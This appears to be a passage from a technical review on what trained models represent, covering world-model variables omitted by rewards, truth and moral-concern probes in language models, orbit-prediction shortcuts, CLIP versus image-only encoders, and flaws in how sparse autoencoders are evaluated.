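Training can leave a variable out of a model even when storing it would improve the model's predictions. Vakalis tested this with a model that predicted the next token in sequences from an artificial environment, where each token was a discrete code for part of an observation. One hidden coefficient determined how strongly a quantity's current value carried over to the next step. The quantity drifted slowly when the coefficient was high and jumped around when it was low, but a single frame looked the same either way.

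A linear readout on products of successive frames was enough to recover the coefficient from the data with an $R^2$ of 0.81. Yet no probe found it in the state of any of the five models trained only to predict the next token. One of these models stored the current frame almost perfectly but did not accumulate the history needed to estimate the coefficient.

Vakalis calculated that knowing the coefficient as accurately as the history allows would reduce the loss on the affected tokens by 0.041 to 0.045 nats, a unit of information. These tokens made up one seventh of the sequence, so the average reduction would be about 0.006 nats per token, or 0.32% to 0.35% of the total loss of about 1.8.

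The same architecture stored the coefficient when given an extra output trained to predict it, so the model had room for it. In one run, a probe recovered the coefficient from the state with an $R^2$ of 0.78. In the other, the model at first only memorised the coefficients of its training episodes, but the probe's $R^2$ reached 0.73 when the extra target had ten times as much weight. This was an exploratory analysis of one environment, with two runs for the added target, so it shows that such an omission is possible but doesn't show how common it is.

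A variable's share of the loss is also an unreliable guide to whether a model will store it. In another experiment, the model could learn a variable either from single frames or from changes over time. Vakalis predicted that it would rely on whichever source reduced the loss more, but it relied on single frames in both settings tested. Near the point where a model begins to learn such a variable from changes over time, 9 of 20 runs with the same setup stored it. Developers who need to know whether a variable is present therefore have to probe the particular model they will use.

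### Correcting a mistaken reward

Suppose a kitchen robot's reward counts clean plates and ignores the temperature of the pans. After the robot burns a pan, the developer adds a penalty for overheating. If the world model represents a cool pan and an overheated pan as the same state, the new penalty can't affect the robot's plans until the developer retrains the encoder on observations that show the difference.

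Grimm and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help here, because it covers only the reward used to define the values. A model can be perfect for planning under the old reward and still make arbitrary predictions about temperature, as in their proof about parts of the state that don't affect value. The omission may also be hard to notice, because MuZero, unlike DreamerV3, doesn't predict images that a person could check for errors.

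A state trained on rewards doesn't always lose what the reward omits. On the plain control tasks, the decoder that Burchi and Timofte attached to MuDreamer could reconstruct the whole image, although no image loss had shaped the state. But plain scenes contain little besides the robot, and MuDreamer had also learned from actions. When videos played behind the robot, the reconstructions lost most of the background, so the state would be little help with a new reward that depended on something there.

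None of these studies trained a model on a flawed reward and then tried to correct it, so this drawback is inferred, fairly directly, from what the states contained.

One response is to train on many varied targets, so that an omission in one reward matters less. Theory and Vakalis's experiments both give this good support, and in the experiments each independent target added a variable. Grimm and colleagues' work on value equivalence is also consistent with it. They show that a large enough set of functions rules out every model except the true one, and they suggest that MuZero may perform well partly because it predicts many quantities for many policies.

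The number required can be large. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 39,600 free numbers. By the paper's bound, ten independent functions, each applied to four sufficiently different policies, can leave up to 36,000 of them undetermined. The bound reaches zero only with 100 functions, as many as there are states.

More targets also don't help the model learn a feature that they all omit. Ten users might have ten rewards that weigh speed against broken plates differently. Each reward is a weighted sum of those two variables, so their supervision rank is at most 2, and none depends on temperature. Adding more policies under one reward has the same weakness, because a feature that affects no policy's value stays unconstrained.

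Choosing varied targets without regard to any purpose might cover variables that the rewards omit, but reconstruction already does something like this, since each pixel's brightness is a separate target. Vakalis's four variables could be read from the pixels, yet the model stored them well only with other targets, because the distractor dominated the reconstruction loss. Varied targets help when at least one depends on the omitted variable and has enough weight relative to the rest of the loss. Vakalis could ensure both conditions because the four variables were known in advance, but a developer with a mistaken reward may not know which variables are missing.

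Training on both reconstruction and several rewards might cover more variables than training on either alone. Vakalis proposes that a model with enough capacity would store every variable that reconstruction, memory or motion provides, plus every variable that the reward targets require. This is still a hypothesis, and it could fail if adding the targets causes the model to drop a variable it stored without them.

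## What models learn about human concerns by predicting text

Language models are the strongest general objection to the worry that reconstruction objectives miss value-relevant features. Pre-training, their first and longest stage of training, rewards only accurate text prediction. Nobody gives the model a reward function or a list of things that matter. Probes still find a good deal of information in it about what people care about, partly because of the loss and partly because of the training text.

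### Next-token prediction as reconstruction

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it uses the tokens so far to give every possible next token a probability. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Without the averaging, the sum equals the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole text, which is the number of bits needed to encode the text exactly using the model. Next-token prediction is therefore a reconstruction objective in which the hidden part of the input is always the next token.

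Unlike squared error on pixels, the loss on a token depends only on the probability the model assigned to it. Information shared by many tokens adds to the loss mainly once, whereas a change in lighting adds error at every pixel. If a report turns out to be in Spanish, the first words add some bits to the loss, but the model can then use them to predict that the following words will be Spanish too.

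### The patient recovered, or the patient died

Suppose a medical report ends with either "the patient recovered" or "the patient died". A model that uses nothing from the rest of the report and gives each ending a probability of 50% has a loss of one bit on the last word. If it instead gives recovery a probability of 95% because most patients recover, its loss is 4.3 bits when the patient died. A model that uses the falling blood pressure described in the report might give death a probability of 90%, which reduces that loss to 0.15 bits.

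Now suppose a camera films the ward in frames of 64 by 64 pixels. The clearest sign of the death may be a flat line on a heart monitor, which changes perhaps 10 pixels by 0.5 each. Missing that change adds 2.5 to a frame's squared error, compared with 10.2 for missing a cloud that dims the whole room by 0.05.

Writers leave out most of what a camera would record and keep what they think a reader needs, so text is filtered for relevance before training begins. A doctor's report on a patient, for example, would not usually mention a cloud in the sky. If the patient died, the rest of a longer document is more likely to mention a funeral or an inquiry, so a model that has stored the outcome predicts those words better too.

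If the report has 300 tokens and the loss averages three bits per token, the last word's one bit is still only about 0.1% of the total. Much of the rest comes from nuisance variation, such as whether the doctor writes "died" or "passed away". Vakalis found that a small model can fail to learn a statistic that accounts for 0.3% of its loss, so this calculation makes it plausible that language models store outcomes but does not prove it.

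### Why prediction can reward tracking truth

Truth is a less obvious case, because a model has to predict false sentences as well as true ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that false statements tend to appear together. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than other pages to call the Earth flat, so a model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

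They tested the idea on artificial four-token texts that work like "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In a share $\rho$ of the texts, both capitals are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that knows every capital but ignores the first pair can give the correct second capital a probability of only about $\rho$. If there are many capitals to choose from, checking the first pair saves an average of

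$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits on the second capital. The saving is one bit when half the texts are true, and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

When 99% of the training texts were true, a small transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear probe could tell true texts from false ones only after about 7,500. The distinction still emerged when 99.9% of the texts were true and making it saved about 0.01 bits, but not when all of them were true. Even a very small saving can therefore be enough for a model to learn the distinction eventually.

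Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta trained on ordinary text, behaves as the theory predicts. The correct answer in a factual sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. On statements about which language a person speaks, a linear probe separated true from false with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the representations in the direction of "true", the correct answer tended to become more likely, even after false sentences. The model therefore appears to use this information as well as store it.

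Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two events labelled "certainly false" appear in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But the label means that an event did not happen, which an article can report truthfully.

In the artificial texts, the "true" pairing is only the one that appears most often. A model that learned truth this way would treat a falsehood as true if most writers repeated it. The SmartVault's human simulator has a similar flaw, since it reports what people would believe.

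### Probes for truth, harm and moral concerns

Developers usually train a language model further after pre-training, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. A probe on the finished model can't show which features came from predicting text. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the finished version of Llama-3.1-8B with its base version, which was only pre-trained.

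They subtracted the average representation of false statements from that of true ones, and used the resulting direction as a probe. They built the probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On the base model, its accuracy ranged from 77% on miscellaneous facts to 97% on Spanish translations and on kinds of animals. The base model's probe also worked on the finished model, with an accuracy within four percentage points of the finished model's own probe. Pre-training had evidently produced the distinction, and later training left it largely unchanged. (Each prompt included four statements already marked true or false, which may have made truth easier to read than it is in ordinary use.)

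Further training changed how the model represented refusal much more than how it represented truth. Du and colleagues found a "refusal direction" in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Adding the base model's direction to its own representations raised its refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 59%, so the base model already had some link between harm and refusal. But that direction had little effect on the finished model, which refused 8% of harmless requests when it was added and all of them when the finished model's own direction was added.

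Base models also represent broader moral concerns, though the signal is weak. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues studied care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in seven base models. For each concern, they computed a direction from about 200 short scenarios and used it to score Reddit posts that people had labelled. They evaluated the scores by AUC, the chance that a random post about the concern scores higher than a random comparison post, where guessing gives 0.5.

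All 35 combinations of model and concern passed the test, but the threshold was an AUC of only 0.55, and choosing the best layer for each combination inflates the scores. Changing the representations gave stronger evidence. In 68 of 70 combinations, across base and finished models, adding a direction to the representations shifted the answers to a moral questionnaire in the expected way and roughly in proportion to the amount added.

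These features may appear early. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports that when researchers probed partly trained models, they found that concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early in pre-training.

Truth is harder to detect when the model writes the statements itself. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe trained on a model's own answers can score well by using clues such as length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, removed this shortcut by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether the added word was right. They added each word equally often to correct and incorrect answers, so an answer's length alone did not indicate whether the added word was right.

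They trained the probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, using three models with two to three billion parameters. The probes' AUC was between 0.57 and 0.74. On Gemma 2, one of the three models, an ordinary probe's AUC fell from 0.77 on the original kind of question to 0.54 on questions about obscure subjects, while the new probe's fell from 0.76 to 0.65. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that common true-or-false probes transfer poorly to new data. Language models thus contain some information about whether their own answers are right, but a probe that works on one benchmark may be nearly useless as a monitor elsewhere.

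### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model may also contain a variable but fail to apply it to a new problem. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planetary orbits, for which the relevant variables are known. They simulated 10 million sequences of positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for unseen solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

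Under Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the transformer had organised what it learned around these variables, it should need only a few examples to learn a new quantity that depends on them. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of the variables, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. They then checked whether planets in similar states received similar predictions. Planets in similar states often received dissimilar predictions, and planets in very different states often received similar ones.

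They also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. After seeing the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, the model predicted it poorly at the others. Vafa and colleagues repeated the test with about 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. It found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance at all. When a simple nearest-neighbour method received the true variables instead, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times, so the examples contained enough information.

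In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The vectors for these tokens start out random, so those for neighbouring positions are initially no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear readout of position from these vectors had an $R^2$ of only 0.86.

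Liu and colleagues instead fed a transformer continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make its predictions more stable. They then varied how many past positions it could use.

| Past positions available | Probe's $R^2$ for force | Probe's $R^2$ for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given 100 past positions, the model seems to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Given only two, it can't fit the ellipse and represents the force instead. The simulated suns all had the same pull, so force depended on position alone and was easier to find than in the original test. Still, the experiment shows that the data and the goal of predicting the next position did not determine which variables the model learned.

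The model with 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately. An ellipse is enough to predict the path of an undisturbed planet, but predicting what happens when a rocket fires its engine requires knowing the force. Including spacecraft in the training data would probably make a model more likely to learn the force.

Vafa and colleagues found similar shortcuts in models trained on moves from the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. Training on moves still taught the models a lot about the board. A transformer trained this way learned to judge which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

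General language models are trained on text about Newton's law, but in a small test three of them also failed to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force, then asked for the remaining values. Most of the predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues did not tell the models that the values were forces, and all three models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best models now.

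### Captions as supervision for images

Text can also train an image encoder. In CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI introduced in 2021, one encoder represents pictures and another their captions. They are trained with a contrastive loss like InfoNCE, which treats a picture and its caption as the two views and the other captions in the batch as negatives. The loss also trains the encoders to match each caption to its picture.

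If one caption in a batch mentions a red kettle and another a blue one, CLIP's image encoder has to represent colour to match the images to the right captions. A joint-embedding model that learns from recoloured copies of photographs would tend to discard colour. The CLIP loss does little to make the encoder represent rust on the kettle if no caption mentions it.

People's silence about a subject therefore affects what such models learn. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that people who caption images systematically omit certain kinds of information, and that models trained on the captions reason poorly about what is missing. The same bias probably affects models trained only on text, because people seldom write down what they expect readers to assume, such as that a pan on a lit stove is hot. Instructions can help, because annotators supply more of the missing information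 when asked.

An encoder trained only on images isn't affected by what captions leave out. For years, though, such encoders did worse than CLIP when connected to language models to answer questions about pictures. Fan and colleagues suspected that the training data were partly responsible, since CLIP had learned from billions of varied web images and the image-only encoders mostly from smaller, narrower collections. They trained CLIP on two billion captioned images and Web-DINO on the same images without captions.

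To compare the encoders, the researchers froze each one and connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B. They then trained the language model and a small connecting network to answer questions about images, and tested the result on 16 benchmarks. CLIP's scores largely stopped improving beyond three billion parameters, while Web-DINO's kept rising up to seven billion, the largest size tested. At five billion parameters and above, Web-DINO could beat CLIP on average. Web-DINO trained on ImageNet alone did not improve with size, so the gains depended on varied images as well as a larger network.

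Smaller Web-DINO models were much worse than CLIP at questions that required reading text or charts. Fan and colleagues tried to close this gap by changing only which images they trained on. The table shows results for encoders with two billion parameters, each trained on two billion examples, with images repeated when the dataset had fewer than that.

| Encoder | Training images | All questions | General questions | Text and charts |
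|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All, with captions | 53.0 | 72.2 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | All | 50.8 | 72.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | The 50.3% containing any text | 53.4 | 73.0 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | The 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 53.7 | 70.7 | 40.4 |

Training on the filtered 1.3% of images raised the score on text and charts by 13.6 points, to above CLIP's, and lowered the score on general questions by 2.1 points. The objective did not change, so the choice of images can determine whether a model learns a useful feature, much as the choice of labels can. CLIP might also have improved if trained on the filtered images, but Fan and colleagues did not test that.

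Masked autoencoders trained on the full collection beat Web-DINO on questions about text and charts at every size tested, but did worse on the other kinds of questions. This fits the earlier handwriting result, where predicting pixels preserved the pen strokes better than joint embedding did.

Captions are therefore not essential for learning good visual features, but people's descriptions still played a part in these experiments. Every image came from a web page with accompanying text, so someone had thought the image worth posting. A model trained on both images and language picked out the charts and documents. The language model then needed pictures paired with questions and answers to use the encoder. Unlike CLIP, Web-DINO alone can't match a picture to the name of an object.

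If a feature is visible in a picture, a developer may be able to replace many captions with well-chosen images and a smaller number of labelled examples. Captions are harder to replace when they contain information that the picture doesn't, such as whether a patient shown in a hospital bed recovered.

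## Sparse autoencoders and the variance they explain

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has already named. To find out what else a language model represents, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a long list of candidate concepts without labels. The SAE is trained to reconstruct the language model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. So, as with models that reconstruct pixels, an SAE could rebuild its input accurately without recovering the concepts in it.

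### How an SAE learns its dictionary

A single number in a language model's activation vector often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the vector, so the directions that represent them overlap. Any one piece of text involves only a few concepts, so its activation vector should be a sum of a few of these directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions.

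Let $x$ be the activation vector for one token. The encoder turns it into a longer vector $z$ whose entries are mostly zero, and the decoder rebuilds $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the columns together form the dictionary. An entry of $z$ and its direction make up one SAE feature. The classic loss is

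$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large entries, which pushes most of them to zero. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries for each token. Without a sparsity rule, a dictionary this large could copy the activations perfectly and reveal nothing about them.

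To name a feature, researchers usually show another language model texts that strongly activate the feature and ask what the texts have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give examples of features from earlier work, including ones for the Byzantine Empire, meningitis symptoms, and the dangers of bleach and ammonia.

Nobody has a list of the true concepts to compare a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) features with, so developers often judge an SAE by the variance it explains. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) took consistently high scores as evidence that their SAEs for the Qwen3 language models were effective. They also noted that the score does not measure how reconstruction errors affect the language model's output.

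### One direction with almost all the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026) describe another weakness of variance explained in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. In the middle layers of many language models, a few values at a few tokens are far larger than all the others. These massive activations can be nearly the same whatever the text. They mark tokens that attract attention from the rest of the text, and the model relies on them to work properly. In the ten models Delisle and Tan studied, massive activations put 70% to 99.9% of the variance on a single direction, the first principal component.

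Let $w$ be this dominant direction's share of the variance. The reconstruction error splits into a part along the dominant direction and a part at right angles to it, and the two squared lengths add up to the total. Write $u$ for the share of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. Then

$$u_{\text{total}} = w\,u_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,u_{\text{rest}} .$$

The SAEs reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it gives

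$$\frac{u_{\text{rest}}}{u_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w} .$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounts for 0.99888 of the variance ($w$), so an SAE that copied only that direction would already explain 99.89%. The actual SAE left 0.00037 of the total variance unexplained, which is about 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction (0.00037/0.00112). The reported error therefore understates the error outside that direction by a factor of about 890.

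| Language model | Variance on the dominant direction | Total variance explained | Rest left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

Of the nine models with these measurements, Qwen had the best reported score but the worst error on the rest. Variance explained is thus a poor way to compare SAEs trained on different language models. Similarly, the high-variance part of photographs was less useful for recognising objects.

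The factor of 890 is an extreme case. Delisle and Tan trained on activations at their original scale, whereas many developers rescale each token's activations or discard the largest ones. Among publicly released SAEs, the error on the rest was typically about 2.1 times the total error for Gemma Scope 2, and 1.02 to 1.05 times for three other collections. The typical ratio for Qwen Scope was 98.8, but it fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan left out tokens with extreme activations, as its developers had done in training.

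### Why the most important features change between runs

To find out which features a language model depends on, researchers set one SAE feature at a time to zero and measure how much the model's prediction loss rises. Delisle and Tan found that in most of their models, the features with the largest effects tended not to reappear when the SAE was retrained from a different random start. They counted a feature as matched if the other SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

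The reason is that an SAE can build the dominant direction in many ways. Suppose an activation has a component of size 100 along the dominant direction $v$. One feature pointing along $v$ can reproduce it with a coefficient of 100. Two features that lean 60 degrees to either side can do so as well, with a coefficient of 100 each:

$$100\,(0.5\,v + 0.87\,u) + 100\,(0.5\,v - 0.87\,u) = 100\,v .$$

The components along $u$ cancel. Any direction perpendicular to $v$ can serve as $u$, so there are infinitely many such pairs. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large they are, so all these solutions have the same loss, and the random initialization determines which one the SAE learns. Delisle and Tan use the term "tiles" for features that together reconstruct the dominant direction.

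Tiles look important because removing one breaks the cancellation. In the example, removing one feature takes away half of the component along $v$ and leaves an error of 87 along $u$, where the activation had no component. To check this, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-50 feature in four models. On average, this raised the loss 88% to 100% as much as removing the whole feature did. Tiles made up about 1% of the features in use, but in GPT-2 they were about 94% of the top 50.

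Penalising the size of the coefficients should favour the single feature, which needs a total of 100 instead of 200. With this penalty, the share of GPT-2's top 50 that had a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. But the number of partly aligned features also rose, from 65 to 1,307 per run, and most of them now recurred, so the SAE did not simply replace its tiles with one feature. SAEs trained with the classic penalty also matched 95% to 100% of their top features in every model tested.

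The share of features with a match also depends on how importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's active values with other active values of the same feature, instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's 50 most important features had a match without any change to the SAE, but only 27.5% did in the language model Pythia-1.4B.

### Removing the dominant direction first

Delisle and Tan propose a repair called bypass, which subtracts the dominant component from each activation and trains the SAE on what remains. They add the exact component back before the reconstruction returns to the language model, so the model still receives the signal it relies on.

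In the models with unstable top features, between 4% and 39.5% of the top 50 features had a match without bypass, and between 73% and 99.5% had one with it. Bypass also freed capacity. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAE for Qwen used about 63 of its 64 active features on directions aligned with the dominant one. With bypass, the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction fell from 33.0% to 21.8%, and substituting the reconstruction for the real activations raised the language model's loss by 44% less. Total variance explained rose only from 99.96% to 99.98%.

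The other models gained much less. Their error on the rest fell by only 0.8% to 4.9% of its original value, and the SAEs still left 11% to 28% of the rest unexplained even with bypass. Across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of features had a match in another run. Delisle and Tan also trained probes on 20 selected features for four text-classification tasks, such as judging sentiment and sorting news by topic. Average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model, so more stable features did not make these concepts easier for the probes to detect.

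Excluding every feature that is even slightly aligned with the dominant direction can give the more stable ranking without retraining an existing SAE. Between 77.5% and 96% of the remaining top 50 features then had a match. This doesn't reduce the reconstruction error, because the dictionary is unchanged.

The remaining instability may be less serious than it appears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features which don't recur individually still lie within groups of directions that do. Different runs seem to divide the same region of activation space differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, and that individual unstable features have little effect. This is compatible with the results for tiles, because Delisle and Tan found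 the reversal only at the very top of the importance ranking. Over all features, importance and stability had a weak positive correlation.

Even so, reproducible groups are of limited help to a developer who wants to label one feature "dangers of bleach and ammonia" and monitor it.

### Testing SAEs on known features

A feature that recurs in every run can still be wrong. To test for this, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which no one could do with a real language model.

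In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Each of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

The most common features were active in about one in 16 examples, and the rarest in about one in 316,000. If two such features are equally strong when active, omitting the rare one adds only about 1/20,000 as much to the average squared error as omitting the common one. An autoencoder leaves out a ball that appears in few frames for the same reason. A feature for a rare but catastrophic plan would be easy to lose in this way.

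The same three designs also failed when Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, so rarity is not the only cause. They explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. TopK found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover the features. The other designs' failure to use it was not apparent from their respectable scores for explained variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on active features.

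### SAEs with random parts

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they restricted what could be learned. One version fixed the dictionary's directions at random. Another fixed the encoder's weights at random, so chance largely determined which texts activated each feature. A "soft-frozen" version let the directions move during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

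The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The probe uses the single best feature to detect a concept. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Single-feature probe accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
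| Soft-frozen directions | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for how well a language model could describe its features, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. Yet in a space of 2,304 dimensions, there is practically no chance that any of the soft-frozen SAE's directions could reach a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given concept. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary can score well on probing by chance, because some of its tens of thousands of features will correlate with almost any concept.

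Fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than partly random ones in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Variance explained was the measure that most reliably separated the two groups, although the artificial test shows that it doesn't guarantee the features are correct. TopK's success in the artificial test did not carry over to Gemma-2-2B, where its partly random versions remained competitive.

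Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) supports their concern. Delisle and Tan report that it found several benchmark measures were noisy and sometimes failed to track the recovery of known features.

### Whitening the activations

If a few directions dominate the activations, whitening can put all directions on the same scale. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that every direction has a variance of 1. A component with variance 900 shrinks by a factor of 30, while one with variance 1 doesn't change.

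In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained SAEs on two language models with and without whitening. They reversed the whitening before measuring reconstruction error, so the scores are comparable.

| SAE | Variance explained, ordinary | Variance explained, whitened | Single-feature probe, ordinary | Single-feature probe, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
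| Classic penalty | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.757 | 0.812 |
| TopK | 0.837 | 0.794 | 0.754 | 0.809 |

Whitening made reconstruction worse but improved probing with both sparsity rules. A developer who chose between these SAEs by variance explained would therefore pick the ones whose features are less useful for detecting concepts. Whitening also made it easier to remove a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession, by deleting features when the SAE used the classic penalty, but the change was not significant with TopK.

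Delisle and Tan found an even sharper conflict in Qwen-2.5-7B. Whitening lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value. With the same number of coefficients, bypass lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 37.6% and also lowered the total error.

Whitening puts all directions on the same scale, whether or not they are relevant. Sarawatula and Klindt point out that some low-variance directions may be noise, and that whitening may lead the SAE to use capacity on them.

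### Preserving what later probes need

An SAE can also learn to keep the information that later probes would use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) adds a loss term that penalises differences between the predictions of two linear probes, one fit to the original activations and the other to the reconstructions. The probes' targets are random, so the method needs no labels.

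The new term changes the price of leaving something out. In a simplified model without the sparsity rule, dropping a direction of variance $v$ costs

$$\text{squared error: } v, \qquad\qquad \text{probe disagreement: } \left(\frac{v}{v+\lambda}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is now the strength of a penalty on large probe weights. At $\lambda = 1$, a direction of variance 900 costs 100 times as much to drop as one of variance 9 under squared error, but only about 1.2 times as much under probe disagreement. Once a probe can read a direction easily, extra variance adds almost nothing.

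The order is still the same, however, because both losses rise with $v$. With random targets, this simplified model keeps the high-variance directions first, as PCA does. It can keep a low-variance signal ahead of a high-variance nuisance only if the developer specifies which targets matter. If the nuisance has variance 9 and the signal has variance 1, their losses are 0.81 and 0.25, so targets that depend on the signal need more than 3.24 times the weight of those that depend on the nuisance. On artificial data, specifying a family of targets this way reduced the median disagreement on new targets from that family by 25.3% without reducing reconstruction quality.

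On GPT-2 with random targets, the method reduced probe disagreement by 10.6% to 11.4% across three pairs of runs, while reconstruction error stayed about the same. Two SAEs with equal error and sparsity can therefore differ in what a probe can read from their reconstructions.

The ordinary SAE still did clearly better on 8.7% to 10.0% of random targets. When Deshpande put the new method's reconstructions back into GPT-2 and tested whether it could complete a sentence with the right one of two names, accuracy was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAE. GPT-2's later layers are fixed, so unlike a new probe they can't adapt to a changed reconstruction. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-160M, probes limited to five features also did very slightly worse with the new method. Information can be preserved in the whole reconstruction without being concentrated in a few features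 that a person could inspect.

### The case for discovery

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs have often done worse than simpler methods at detecting or steering towards a concept the researcher has already chosen, a comparison that matters for practical monitoring. They expect SAEs to do worse at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. But they argue that SAEs are well suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to look for, which an ordinary probe cannot do.

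Researchers have used SAE features to study what people value. One study used them to identify properties of chatbot responses that predict human preferences in RLHF data. It found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject responses that emphasised environmental sustainability. Another used them to identify concepts that predict how much attention a news headline gets. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found those hypotheses more helpful.

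Unreliable features are also less of a problem for discovery than for monitoring. Once a researcher has used an SAE to identify a concept that might matter, they can label the data for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A feature that misses half the relevant headlines can still lead to a correct hypothesis, but a monitor built on it would miss half the cases.

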